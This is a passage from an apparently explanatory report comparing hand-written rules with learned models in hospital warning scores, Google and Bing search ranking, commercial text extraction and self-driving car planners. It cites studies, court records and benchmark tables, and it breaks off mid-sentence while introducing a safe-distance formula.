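Estimating a treatment policy's survival rate from only the past patients whose care matched it can be misleading. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients. Eighty had mild illness, got no treatment and survived. Twenty were critically ill and got treatment, and ten of them died, so overall survival was 90%. A policy of never treating anyone matches the records of only the 80 mild cases. Its estimated survival rate is therefore 100%, higher than the doctors' 90%, even though most of the critical patients would probably die without treatment.

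*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* describes this problem in sepsis research. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so the records contain almost no evidence against a policy that withholds it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, notes that systems that learn from such records assume the data contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which is rarely true. An experienced doctor may give more of a drug because a patient looks sicker than the recorded measurements would indicate. A program that uses only those measurements may then attribute the patient's death to the drug. This is the opposite of the error in the asthma case, where treatment made a dangerous condition look safe.

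Researchers still use past records to judge learned policies. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* did so for a system that chooses among 18 combinations of ventilator settings. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also used experts' ratings of the possible treatments in each test case, a check that doesn't depend on what earlier doctors did. A randomized trial would be more convincing than either. Researchers could test a learned policy in a trial as they tested the 6-milliliter rule, if they kept the policy fixed during the trial.

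### Adding up a warning score

On ordinary wards, nurses need to notice when a patient is getting worse. Hospitals across England use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians recommends. A nurse takes seven observations and gives each between 0 and 3 points. Here is the score for an invented patient:

| Observation | Patient | Range that scores 0 | Points |
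|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 12–20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 111–219 | 1 |
| Pulse | 111 | 51–90 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 36.1–38.0°C | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 |

A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. None of this patient's observations is extreme by itself, but their total calls for an emergency assessment. Any nurse can check the sum without a computer and tell the doctor which observations are abnormal.

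The cutoffs are crude. A pulse of 110 instead of 111 would score 1 point and lower the patient's total to 6. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that the score produces many false alarms and that its designers relied on expert opinion and left out age, frailty and laboratory results.

### Learned scores on the same wards

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. Three were simple points tables, and three were commercial products that the paper classes as AI. The study tested how well each score predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The last two columns use an alert level for each score that is roughly comparable to 5 points on NEWS, the original version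 of NEWS2.

| Score | Type | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorating patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| NEWS2 | Points table | 0.831 | 29.5% | 82.2% |
| NEWS | Points table | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% |
| MEWS | Points table | 0.757 | 36.3% | 82.6% |

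The best learned score, eCART, uses boosted trees. It flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more of the 16,693 who deteriorated. Nurses at a hospital that keeps NEWS for its simplicity therefore spend more time responding to alerts. But replacing NEWS with Epic's index would have produced more alerts and flagged fewer of the patients who deteriorated.

The researchers' affiliations include AgileMD, which sells eCART. eCART had a similar lead over NEWS in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, with an AUC of 0.834 against 0.766. The evidence against Epic's index is more mixed, since the index appeared to do better than NEWS in two of three earlier academic studies. Edelson and colleagues also cite studies that linked an earlier version of eCART, and a program at the health system Kaiser Permanente, to fewer deaths after hospitals started using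 them. A good learned score can probably save lives, but hospitals can't assume that every score on the market performs well.

### Why simple weights lose so little

The psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, offers an explanation for why a points table can match two commercial AI products. If people choose the right measurements and know whether a high value of each is good or bad, the exact weights matter surprisingly little.

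Suppose two warning signs, x and y, have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. The ideal score is 2x + y, but a doctor simply uses x + y. The correlation r between the signs determines how closely the two scores agree:

**correlation of the scores = (3 + 3r) ÷ √((5 + 4r) × (2 + 2r)) = 4.5 ÷ √21 ≈ 0.98**

The doctor's relative weights are wrong by a factor of two, but the two scores rank patients almost identically. This is partly because patients who are high on one sign tend to be high on the other, but the scores would have a correlation of 0.95 even if the signs were unrelated.

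Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns when there are few cases to learn from. In one of Dawes's examples, equal weights predicted university students' grades with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for regression weights tested on students not used to fit them. Rudin makes a similar point about credit scoring, that many different models can be about equally accurate on well-prepared data.

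Dawes's argument covers the weights but not the choice of measurements. Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead partly to dozens of additional inputs, including trends such as the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours, and partly to its ability to learn interactions between inputs. A hospital could add some of these inputs to a points table, but with more than a few, nurses would need a computer to calculate the score.

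### Epic's sepsis models

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. It flagged 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

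Later tests elsewhere gave varied results, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* calculated an average AUC of 0.65. These results differ from Epic's partly because the company had defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition, based on billing codes alone, was imprecise and not the one that is clinically meaningful for health systems or patients.

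Epic's first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, with a structure close to a scorecard's, so complexity had little to do with its failure. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one cause was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on those orders may come too late to help. Readable weights provide control only if someone with the right knowledge reads them and can change them.

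The same study tested Epic's second model, a boosted-tree model that each health system had adjusted to its own past patients. On 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first model at all four. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

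The score needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. The AUC also depends on whether researchers judge a model once per patient or on every prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many judge such models only once per patient. When Wong and colleagues judged every prediction separately in their 2026 study, the second model's AUC over a whole hospital stay was only 0.72 to 0.83. Nurses and doctors see the individual predictions, so these lower figures are closer to their experience.

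### What the rules cost

Hand-written scores cause alert fatigue too. In the Yale study, when a reading reached 5 points on NEWS, the patient died or went to intensive care within 24 hours only 9.5% of the time, versus 17.3% for eCART at the comparable level. Staff who see that most alerts are false alarms may start to ignore them.

People with certain chronic lung diseases may normally have an oxygen saturation of 90%, which scores 3 points on the usual scale even when they are stable. NEWS2 therefore has a second scale for them, on which 88 to 92% scores 0. The exception makes sense medically, but nurses have to know which scale to use, and Edelson and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC between NEWS2 and the original NEWS.

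*Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care*, a study of how staff take patients off ventilators, explains that researchers develop protocols under controlled conditions, which often don't reflect the patients and resources on a real ward. A clinician who departs from a protocol may be making a mistake or may have noticed something its writers didn't consider, so forcing everyone to follow it would prevent useful departures as well as mistakes.

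Rules are also slow to change. According to *Context factors in clinical decision-making*, new guidelines often take several years to reach routine practice. Learned models can face the same delay. In August 2025, three years after Epic released its second sepsis model, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first.

### Regulation and language models

American law gives software makers a reason to show how their products arrive at recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A points table easily meets that condition. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that software that checks patients' records for signs of deterioration and alerts staff is a medical device, but by the time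 of the Yale study, the agency had cleared only two general early warning scores, eCART and the Rothman Index.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance in January 2026. The agency now generally doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for the exemption. That should make it easier to sell software that turns a protocol into one specific instruction. Clinicians must still be able to review the reasons for the recommendation, which is harder to arrange for a large neural network than for a list of rules.

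Language models could read clinical reports while a written protocol still specifies who responds and how. *Radiology-to-Surgical Consultation Timing for Suspected Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* found that 99.8% of patients whose scans showed appendicitis had a surgical evaluation, but that the request for one typically came half an hour after the result. The researchers propose that software, possibly a language model, could recognize the finding in the radiologist's report and alert the surgeons at once.

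Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model within a fixed procedure. At set points during a visit, its software sends the clinician's notes to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can choose whether to read a yellow warning but must look at a red one before continuing. They make the final decision. In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits, Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the model, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

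## Web search ranking and commercial text extraction

Google's engineers wrote the company's search ranking formula largely by hand until 2015, even though two facts favored a learned model. Bad search results rarely hurt anyone, and Google has far more data to learn from than any hospital. The engineers have since added powerful learned models, but only as parts of a formula they can still read. Most of the evidence for this comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google, in which the company had to explain its ranking in unusual detail.

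### What Google means by "hand-crafted"

In testimony published by The Capitol Forum (2023), Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, described how Google ranks pages. A typical search may match millions of pages. Google retrieves tens of thousands of them, cuts these to several hundred with a quick score, and uses its best scoring functions to choose the ten or so links that people see. The scores combine many signals, which are numerical measures of a page, such as how well its words match the search or how recent it is.

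In February 2025, Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim briefed an expert witness in the case, with Google's lawyers on the call. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), almost every signal is hand-crafted except the learned models RankBrain and DeepRank. Engineers look at the data for a signal, choose a curve, such as an S-shaped sigmoid, and work out its thresholds. In the extreme case, an engineer picks the curve's midpoint by hand, but engineers fit most signals by regression, much as lenders do with scorecards, using page content, users' clicks and ratings from paid reviewers.

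Some signals need no fitting. Navboost, which uses 13 months of clicks, is "just a big table" of how often people clicked each page for each search, according to testimony by former Google engineer Eric Lehman quoted in Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals*.

One of Google's basic signals is how long people stay on a page before they return to the results. In this invented example, an engineer turns that time into a score with a sigmoid:

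**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − m) ÷ 10))**

Here t is the average stay in seconds and m is the midpoint, where the score is 0.5. A regression has set m at 30. The engineer then notices that people stay about 30 seconds on pages with misleading headlines, which gives those pages half the available credit, so she raises m to 40.

| Average stay | Score with m = 30 | Score with m = 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
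| 20 seconds | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| 30 seconds | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| 60 seconds | 0.95 | 0.88 | −0.07 |
| 120 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Before she runs any searches, she can work out that no page's score will rise and none will fall by more than 0.245. If the ranking formula doubles this score and adds it to the others, two pages can swap places only if their totals were less than 0.49 apart. She can't tell which searches contain such pairs, so she still has to test the change. Google has about 16,000 raters worldwide for such tests, and they follow a public 160-page guide to what counts as a good result.

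### Finding the fault

Kim said that Google hand-crafts most signals because "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes how Nayak showed the same expert witness the way engineers look for a fault. He typed in a search and opened a debugging window that listed the ten links with a score for each main signal and a total. Engineers can also compare any two links signal by signal to see why one outranks the other, much as a lender finds the reasons for a refusal by subtracting one set of points from another.

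Google has had to fix many faults in its ranking signals. One early signal was based partly on how many other pages linked to a page. Advertisers exploited this with content farms, large sites of nearly useless articles that they paid students 50 cents per article to write. Google responded by creating a team to develop new signals of page quality.

Training a model on clicks alone would not have solved that problem. Nayak testified that small improvements in page quality tend to reduce clicks, because people are drawn to misleading headlines. A model that learned only to predict clicks would promote pages with such headlines. Google also trains models on raters' judgments, but people first have to decide what a good result is.

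Engineers at Google also worried about rare disasters. KDnuggets' *Can a Machine Learning Algorithm ever be fully trusted?* (2008) summarizes the investor and blogger Anand Rajaraman's 2008 report of a conversation with Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. According to this second-hand account, Google had a learned ranking model that gave results very similar to those of its hand-made formula, but the company didn't switch, partly because the model might make catastrophic errors on searches it had never seen. If the learned model was no better on ordinary searches, Google had little reason to accept even a small risk of disaster.

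Hand-crafting took a lot of work. Kim said the signal for how well a page matches a search was in constant development until about 2020. He had a reason to stress the effort, because the government wanted the court to make Google share data with competitors. Kim argued repeatedly that competitors could use the data to copy signals that had taken Google years to build. However, the 2008 account was written more than a decade before the lawsuit, and it supports his description of the history.

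### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, written by Google engineers, states the principle that changing anything changes everything. Two signals are enough to show why this happens.

Suppose a model estimates a page's quality from its links and its clicks, each measured as a distance above or below average. Each signal equals the page's true quality plus a random error, and the errors are typically as large as the real differences between pages. The best-fitting formula gives the signals equal weight:

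**estimated quality = 1/3 × links + 1/3 × clicks**

Engineers then remove spam from the link data, which halves the typical error in that signal, and retrain the model. The best fit is now:

**estimated quality = 2/3 × links + 1/6 × clicks**

The new formula gives clicks half as much weight as before, even though nobody changed the click data. A page with average links and a click score of 3 therefore falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The formula is more accurate overall, so the model works as its builders intended. But an engineer who only wanted to clean up links has also demoted popular pages with few links, and she may not find out until someone complains.

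If the engineers had fixed the two weights by hand, the click weight would have stayed at 1/3 until someone changed it. They would have gained less from the improved link data, but they could have foreseen the change. Anyone can see what retraining did to two weights, but in a large neural network, similar shifts spread over millions of weights that have no separate meaning.

If a second model corrects the first one's mistakes and engineers then improve the first, the second still corrects for the old mistakes, and the combined results may get worse. Hand-written rules can also become entangled, as those of TCAS II did. Google would see the same shift in weights if it refitted several of its signals together.

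### Bing's learned ranking

Kim contrasted Google with Microsoft, describing Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as a very complex system optimized by machine learning. He said this makes it hard for engineers to locate faults, that deep learning has made the problem worse, and that Google has a big advantage as a result. Kim works for a competitor, but Microsoft's own statements support part of what he said.

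Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, updated in March 2025, states that Bing ranks pages using machine learning trained on users' behavior and on labels from human judges or from AI systems that people oversee. Microsoft's *RankNet* reports that the company began this work in 2004 and released three generations of ranking algorithms, the last using boosted trees. Search Engine Roundtable (2019) reported that two Bing employees at a conference in January 2019 guessed that more than 90% of the core ranking algorithm was machine learning.

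One of them, Frédéric Dubut, wrote the next month that relatively few people even within Bing truly understood how core ranking worked. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2019), which reported his comment, noted that Google had implied much the same about its own algorithm. That December, according to Search Engine Roundtable, Dubut wrote that anyone using machine learning in a live product has to be comfortable with a model that is occasionally wrong. Bing's staff had evidently accepted this risk, which had worried Google in 2008.

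Microsoft's statements don't show that Bing's engineers take longer to fix faults, or that its results are worse because of machine learning. Nayak testified that Google had led Bing by about three to four points on Google's 100-point quality scale. That is a large gap, since he estimated that removing all of Wikipedia would lower Google's score by only about half a point. But Google designed the scale and chose the raters, and it also had far more data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted that the 13 months of user data behind Navboost equal more than 17 years of Bing's. Google's lead may therefore have little to do with hand-crafting.

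### Learned signals in a readable formula

By 2015, Google was giving up too much search quality by keeping learned models out of ranking. Nayak testified that RankBrain, which Google introduced that year, improved search quality more than any other single launch he could remember. DeepRank later brought the biggest improvement since RankBrain.

Both models help Google interpret the meaning of words. RankBrain ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same, while DeepRank accounts for order and context. For the search "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", Google used to return a page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, it returned one about whether a friend or relative can pick up a patient's prescription.

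Google adds these models' outputs to its ranking formula as additional signals and balances them against others, such as page quality. Nayak said that this preserves "a modicum of control". Alba and Nylen (2023) report in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* that he also told the court it would be risky for anyone to turn everything over to deep learning.

The benefit depends on how much weight the formula gives a model. Suppose DeepRank can add at most 3 points to a page's total. Then even a badly wrong DeepRank score can't lift a page past a competitor that leads by more than 3 points on everything else. Engineers can lower that limit in one place, but they can't correct the model's error by moving a threshold. Google has tried to make such errors easier to find. Kim described a system called eDeepRank that is meant to break a language model's signal into components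 engineers can understand. Nayak said Google had found it could split DeepRank's output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining the two kinds gave better results.

Google divides the work differently when someone may be suicidal. People decided that the search page should show a helpline, and a learned classifier determines when it appears. The classifier has to detect when a person is in crisis without responding to every search that contains the word "suicide". Nayak testified that a newer language model, MUM, let Google double the feature's coverage in seven languages, but he didn't say how often the helpline appeared by mistake.

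### RankEmbed, AI Overviews and AI Mode

Kim's list of exceptions left out RankEmbed, another learned signal, which Nayak named in his own call. RankEmbed turns the search and each page into lists of numbers and compares the lists. Pages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so RankEmbed can find a relevant page that doesn't contain the words in the search. According to the court, it gave better results than earlier ranking models while using a hundredth as much training data.

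Nayak testified in 2023 that a later version of RankEmbed particularly helped with rare searches, but in 2025 he said that RankEmbed can do poorly on them. Both could be true if RankEmbed finds good pages that other methods miss but makes mistakes when used by itself.

FastSearch, which supplies Google's Gemini language models with web results, ranks pages using RankEmbed signals. The court found that it is faster than ordinary Google Search but gives lower-quality results. This suggests that quality may fall when RankEmbed has a larger role, but FastSearch also retrieves fewer pages, so the missing hand-made signals may not be the only reason.

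In 2024, Google began to place AI Overviews above its links, using a Gemini model to summarize the search results. The ranking formula still helps determine which pages the model summarizes, and signals from the search results help determine whether a summary appears. But the model generates the wording, and engineers can't trace a false sentence to a threshold as they can a badly ranked link. The court noted that basing answers on search results reduces invented facts, not that it eliminates them.

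In 2025, Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, testified that US searches had risen by 1.5 to 2% since Google introduced AI Overviews and that people who used the feature were more satisfied. Google has also added AI Mode, which lets people explore a subject in more depth. Chief executive Sundar Pichai testified that people ask longer questions in AI Mode and that he expected it to become a deeper part of search.

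Google may not keep the readable formula in its present form. In the January 2025 call, Nayak said that Google was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", including how it retrieves pages, ranks them and displays results, with language models in a more prominent role. The consideration he mentioned was how long the models take to run, and faster computers could remove that obstacle.

### Rules in commercial text extraction

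Companies that sell text-extraction software also kept using hand-written rules long after researchers had moved on to machine learning. This software pulls facts such as names, dates and prices out of documents. A simple rule might extract any eight-digit number that follows the words "invoice number".

Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013), in *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, compared 41 commercial products with 177 research papers on extracting names and similar items. They counted a vendor as large if it was a public company or had more than $100 million in revenue.

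| Method | Research papers, 2003–2012 | All vendors, 2013 | Large vendors, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 3.5% | 45% | 67% |
| Rules and machine learning | 21% | 22% | 17% |
| Machine learning only | 75% | 33% | 17% |

The researchers attribute the difference to how the two groups measure success. Academics score a program against a fixed set of correct answers. A business may define "revenue" in its own way, change the definition later, and care more about some mistakes than others. In a lawsuit, for example, missing an executive's name is worse than missing someone else's. If a customer wants full names without titles such as "Dr.", a developer can remove a few rules, whereas in 2013 a learned model had to be retrained from scratch. Many companies also could not practically collect enough labeled examples.

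Chiticariu and her colleagues worked at IBM, which sold rule-based extraction software, so they had an interest in the conclusion. They classified products partly from vendors' own literature and did not test which ones worked best. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because they found that some academics disguised their rules with terms such as "entity type constraints".

Language models have since weakened several of these arguments. A developer can now ask a model in one sentence to leave out titles, often without labeled examples or retraining. But the new instruction may also change other answers, and she can't trace a mistake to its cause as she could with a rule.

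Rules also take much less computation to run. Chiticariu and colleagues reported that their rules could process on the order of a megabyte of text per second on one processor core. At that speed, a million emails of five kilobytes each would take about 83 minutes. A language model would have to read more than a billion tokens for the same job.

*Accelerating Human Authorship of Information Extraction Rules* (Freitag, Cadigan and colleagues, 2022) argues that rules are faster early in the development of a new extractor and studies whether software can help people write them. Language models make writing rules easier. A company can have a model draft the rules from a few sample documents, have a developer correct them, and then process the remaining documents without the model. If the documents vary too much for rules, the company can use the model for extraction and check the output with simple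 hand-written code, such as a check that rejects any invoice total that doesn't appear in the original document.

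## Planning software in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a shift from hand-authored to learned behavior. Early teams wrote rules for their planners, the programs that decide where a car goes next, and in 2023 a mostly rule-based planner still won a major competition. Since then, learned planners have matched rule-based ones in simulation, and both Tesla and Waymo now use large neural networks to choose the car's path. Waymo also has a separate system that checks each path before the car follows it.

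### What a planner does

A self-driving car's software detects what is around it and predicts how other road users will move. The planner uses this to produce a trajectory, a list of positions and times for the car over the next few seconds. A controller then turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking. If a van is blocking the lane, for example, the planner determines whether the car waits or goes around it.

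Rules suited the first planners because traffic law already consists of written rules, and engineers could find out why a car had braked by checking which condition applied. Engineers also had little public driving data to train a model on. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) lists among the rule-based systems Stanley and Boss, which won driverless races held by the US defense research agency DARPA in 2005 and 2007.

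One widely used rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) from 2000, sets how hard a car accelerates behind another:

**acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (s* ÷ s)²]**

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the desired gap, and a the car's maximum acceleration. Suppose a is 1 meter per second squared, the target speed is 15 meters per second (about 34 mph), and the desired gap is fixed at 20 meters, although the full model widens it with speed. At 12 meters per second with a gap of 40 meters, the car accelerates at 0.34 meters per second squared. With a gap of 20 meters, it brakes gently at 0.41 meters per second squared, and with a gap of 10 meters, it brakes at 3.41. An engineer can calculate the response to any speed and gap in advance, but the formula doesn't cover steering, such as going around a parked van.

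### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, the simulator replays a recorded drive while the planner repeatedly predicts where the car will go next. The planner's score depends on how closely its predictions match the human driver's path, which the car follows whatever the planner predicts. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the simulated car, so each decision affects the situations it must plan for next.

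Small errors can add up in a closed loop. If a planner always points the car one degree to the left of the road's direction at 10 meters per second, the car drifts about 17 centimeters every second. In an open-loop test, each eight-second prediction starts from the human's position, so the average error is only about 70 centimeters. In a closed-loop test, a car with 85 centimeters to spare on each side would leave its lane after five seconds. Human drivers rarely drift that far, so a model trained on their recordings would have few examples of how to recover.

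Open-loop tests can also penalize good driving. If the human took one lane and the planner safely takes another, the planner loses points.

The other cars in a closed-loop test can be non-reactive, repeating their recorded movements even if the tested car is in the way, or reactive, responding to the tested car. In nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, the reactive cars use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) formula.

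### The nuPlan challenge of 2023

Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. Each team's final score was the average of one open-loop score and two closed-loop scores, one for each kind of traffic.

PDM-Closed, the core of the planner, searches the map for a route and takes the center of the lane as its starting point. It assumes that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction. It generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions (the center of the lane and one meter to either side). It simulates four seconds of each proposal, scores the results on compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best one. If the best proposal would still lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

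To raise the open-loop score, the team added a learned component that adjusts only the trajectory positions more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a trajectory, so this component had no effect on the driving. When they let a network adjust the whole trajectory, the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

They also compared planners on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each, with scores out of 100:

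| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with a network for later positions | 84 | 92 |

The learned planners copied human drivers better but drove worse. PlanCNN drove best of the three, possibly because its inputs didn't include the car's current motion. A planner that receives this input can get a good open-loop score by continuing whatever the car is already doing. A simple network that received only the current motion scored 69 in the open loop and 51 in the closed loop.

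The test also favored PDM-Closed. The simulator supplied a detailed map and the exact position of everything nearby, which a real car can't reliably get. The planner's scoring function closely resembled the benchmark's. PDM-Closed scored 92 without ever changing lanes, so lane changes can't have mattered much to the score.

All the leading teams in the challenge combined learned predictions with hand-written corrections. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark and the challenge, concluded that learned planners needed this extra processing to drive in a closed loop.

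### Learned planners in 2025 and 2026

That conclusion no longer holds for the best learned planners. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) list newer results on the same 1,118 scenarios. The last column gives scores on interPlan, a harder test with more interaction and unfamiliar situations.

| Planner | Type | nuPlan, reactive traffic | interPlan |
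|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Learned from recordings | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned from recordings | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and error | 90.6 | – |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by trial and error | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | Rules that choose between two planners | 94.2 | 54.1 |

CaRL and GIGAFLOW, which used reinforcement learning in simulation, did much better than the two planners that learned from recordings. This suggests that the main weakness in 2023 was copying human drivers rather than learning itself. People still have to write the reward, as they did for Gran Turismo Sophy.

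PDM-Closed does far worse on interPlan, which also takes lane changes into account. Poor predictions of other cars explain little of the drop. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), giving the planner perfect predictions raised its interPlan score only from 42.5 to 47.0. The two planners that learned from recordings did worse than PDM-Closed, so unusual situations are hard for both hand-authored and learned planners.

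Replaying the human driver's own path scores only 80 in reactive traffic, where the other cars no longer move as they did in the recording, so a score above 90 doesn't mean that a planner drives better than a person. The ranking also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) made the other cars react more realistically, some planners changed rank.

Look tested whether rules still work with imperfect perception. He took UniAD, a learned driving model from 2023, and replaced only its planner, using 16 textbook planners in turn. The planners received UniAD's estimates of the scene from camera images, but no detailed map. The simulator, HUGSIM, creates camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds cars that stand still, approach or steer at the tested car.

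Nine of the 16 scored higher than UniAD's planner. The best scored 41.8 out of 100 and hit a standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner scored 32.0 and hit one in 31. The best had no advantage when another car steered at it. The textbook planner completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, so UniAD's perception was good enough to avoid at least those crashes.

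UniAD is an older model, however, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) presents a learned planner that doesn't copy human trajectories. It scored 95.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM, another successor test, and 59.4 on NAVSIM's harder version. NAVSIM is only partly closed-loop, because it scores a planned four-second trajectory rather than letting the planner keep driving.

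### What Tesla and Waymo changed

Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software reached customers in early 2024. According to its release notes, a single neural network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Such a system is called end-to-end because one network handles everything from camera images to driving. Engineers can no longer correct a bad turn by editing a rule. Version 12 still required a driver to watch the road as a safety check and take over when necessary.

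Waymo runs driverless robotaxis. According to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of its large model combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Another part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this part can prompt the car to turn around even though the lane is clear. The model then generates a trajectory, and a separate validation layer checks it. Because the full model is too big to run in a car, Waymo trains a smaller one to reproduce its behavior.

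The model also produces a readable description of the objects and the road, which the validation layer can check. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that Waymo moved from many specialized modules to a few large models so that data, rather than "brittle human priors", would determine what is relevant. But the article calls the validation layer non-negotiable.

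That layer compares each trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes it as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques like reinforcement learning, so it is probably harder to verify than the simple monitor in a Simplex design. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh". He was criticizing competitors' end-to-end systems, so he had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

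### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, which is a general reason to expect rules to lose. He says built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

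Driving partly fits this pattern. The best score by a purely learned planner in nuPlan's reactive traffic rose from 72 in the 2023 comparison to 93.8, and the planner that scored 93.8 learned through large amounts of simulated practice. Waymo's complaint about human priors is close to Sutton's argument.

But Mosaic, which has the highest scores in the table, uses hand-written rules to check and choose trajectories, and Waymo still relies on detailed maps. Look's results show that a learned planner can lose to textbook methods when both have the same information. Sutton could reply that his lesson is about the long run and that a few years of benchmarks can't refute it.

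His argument is about performance, but control involves more than that. Even if a learned planner outperformed every alternative, regulators could still want limits that people can read and test.

### Safe distances as a check

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Like the runtime monitors in aircraft, RSS can guard any planner, hand-written or learned.

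When one car follows another, the minimum safe distance is:

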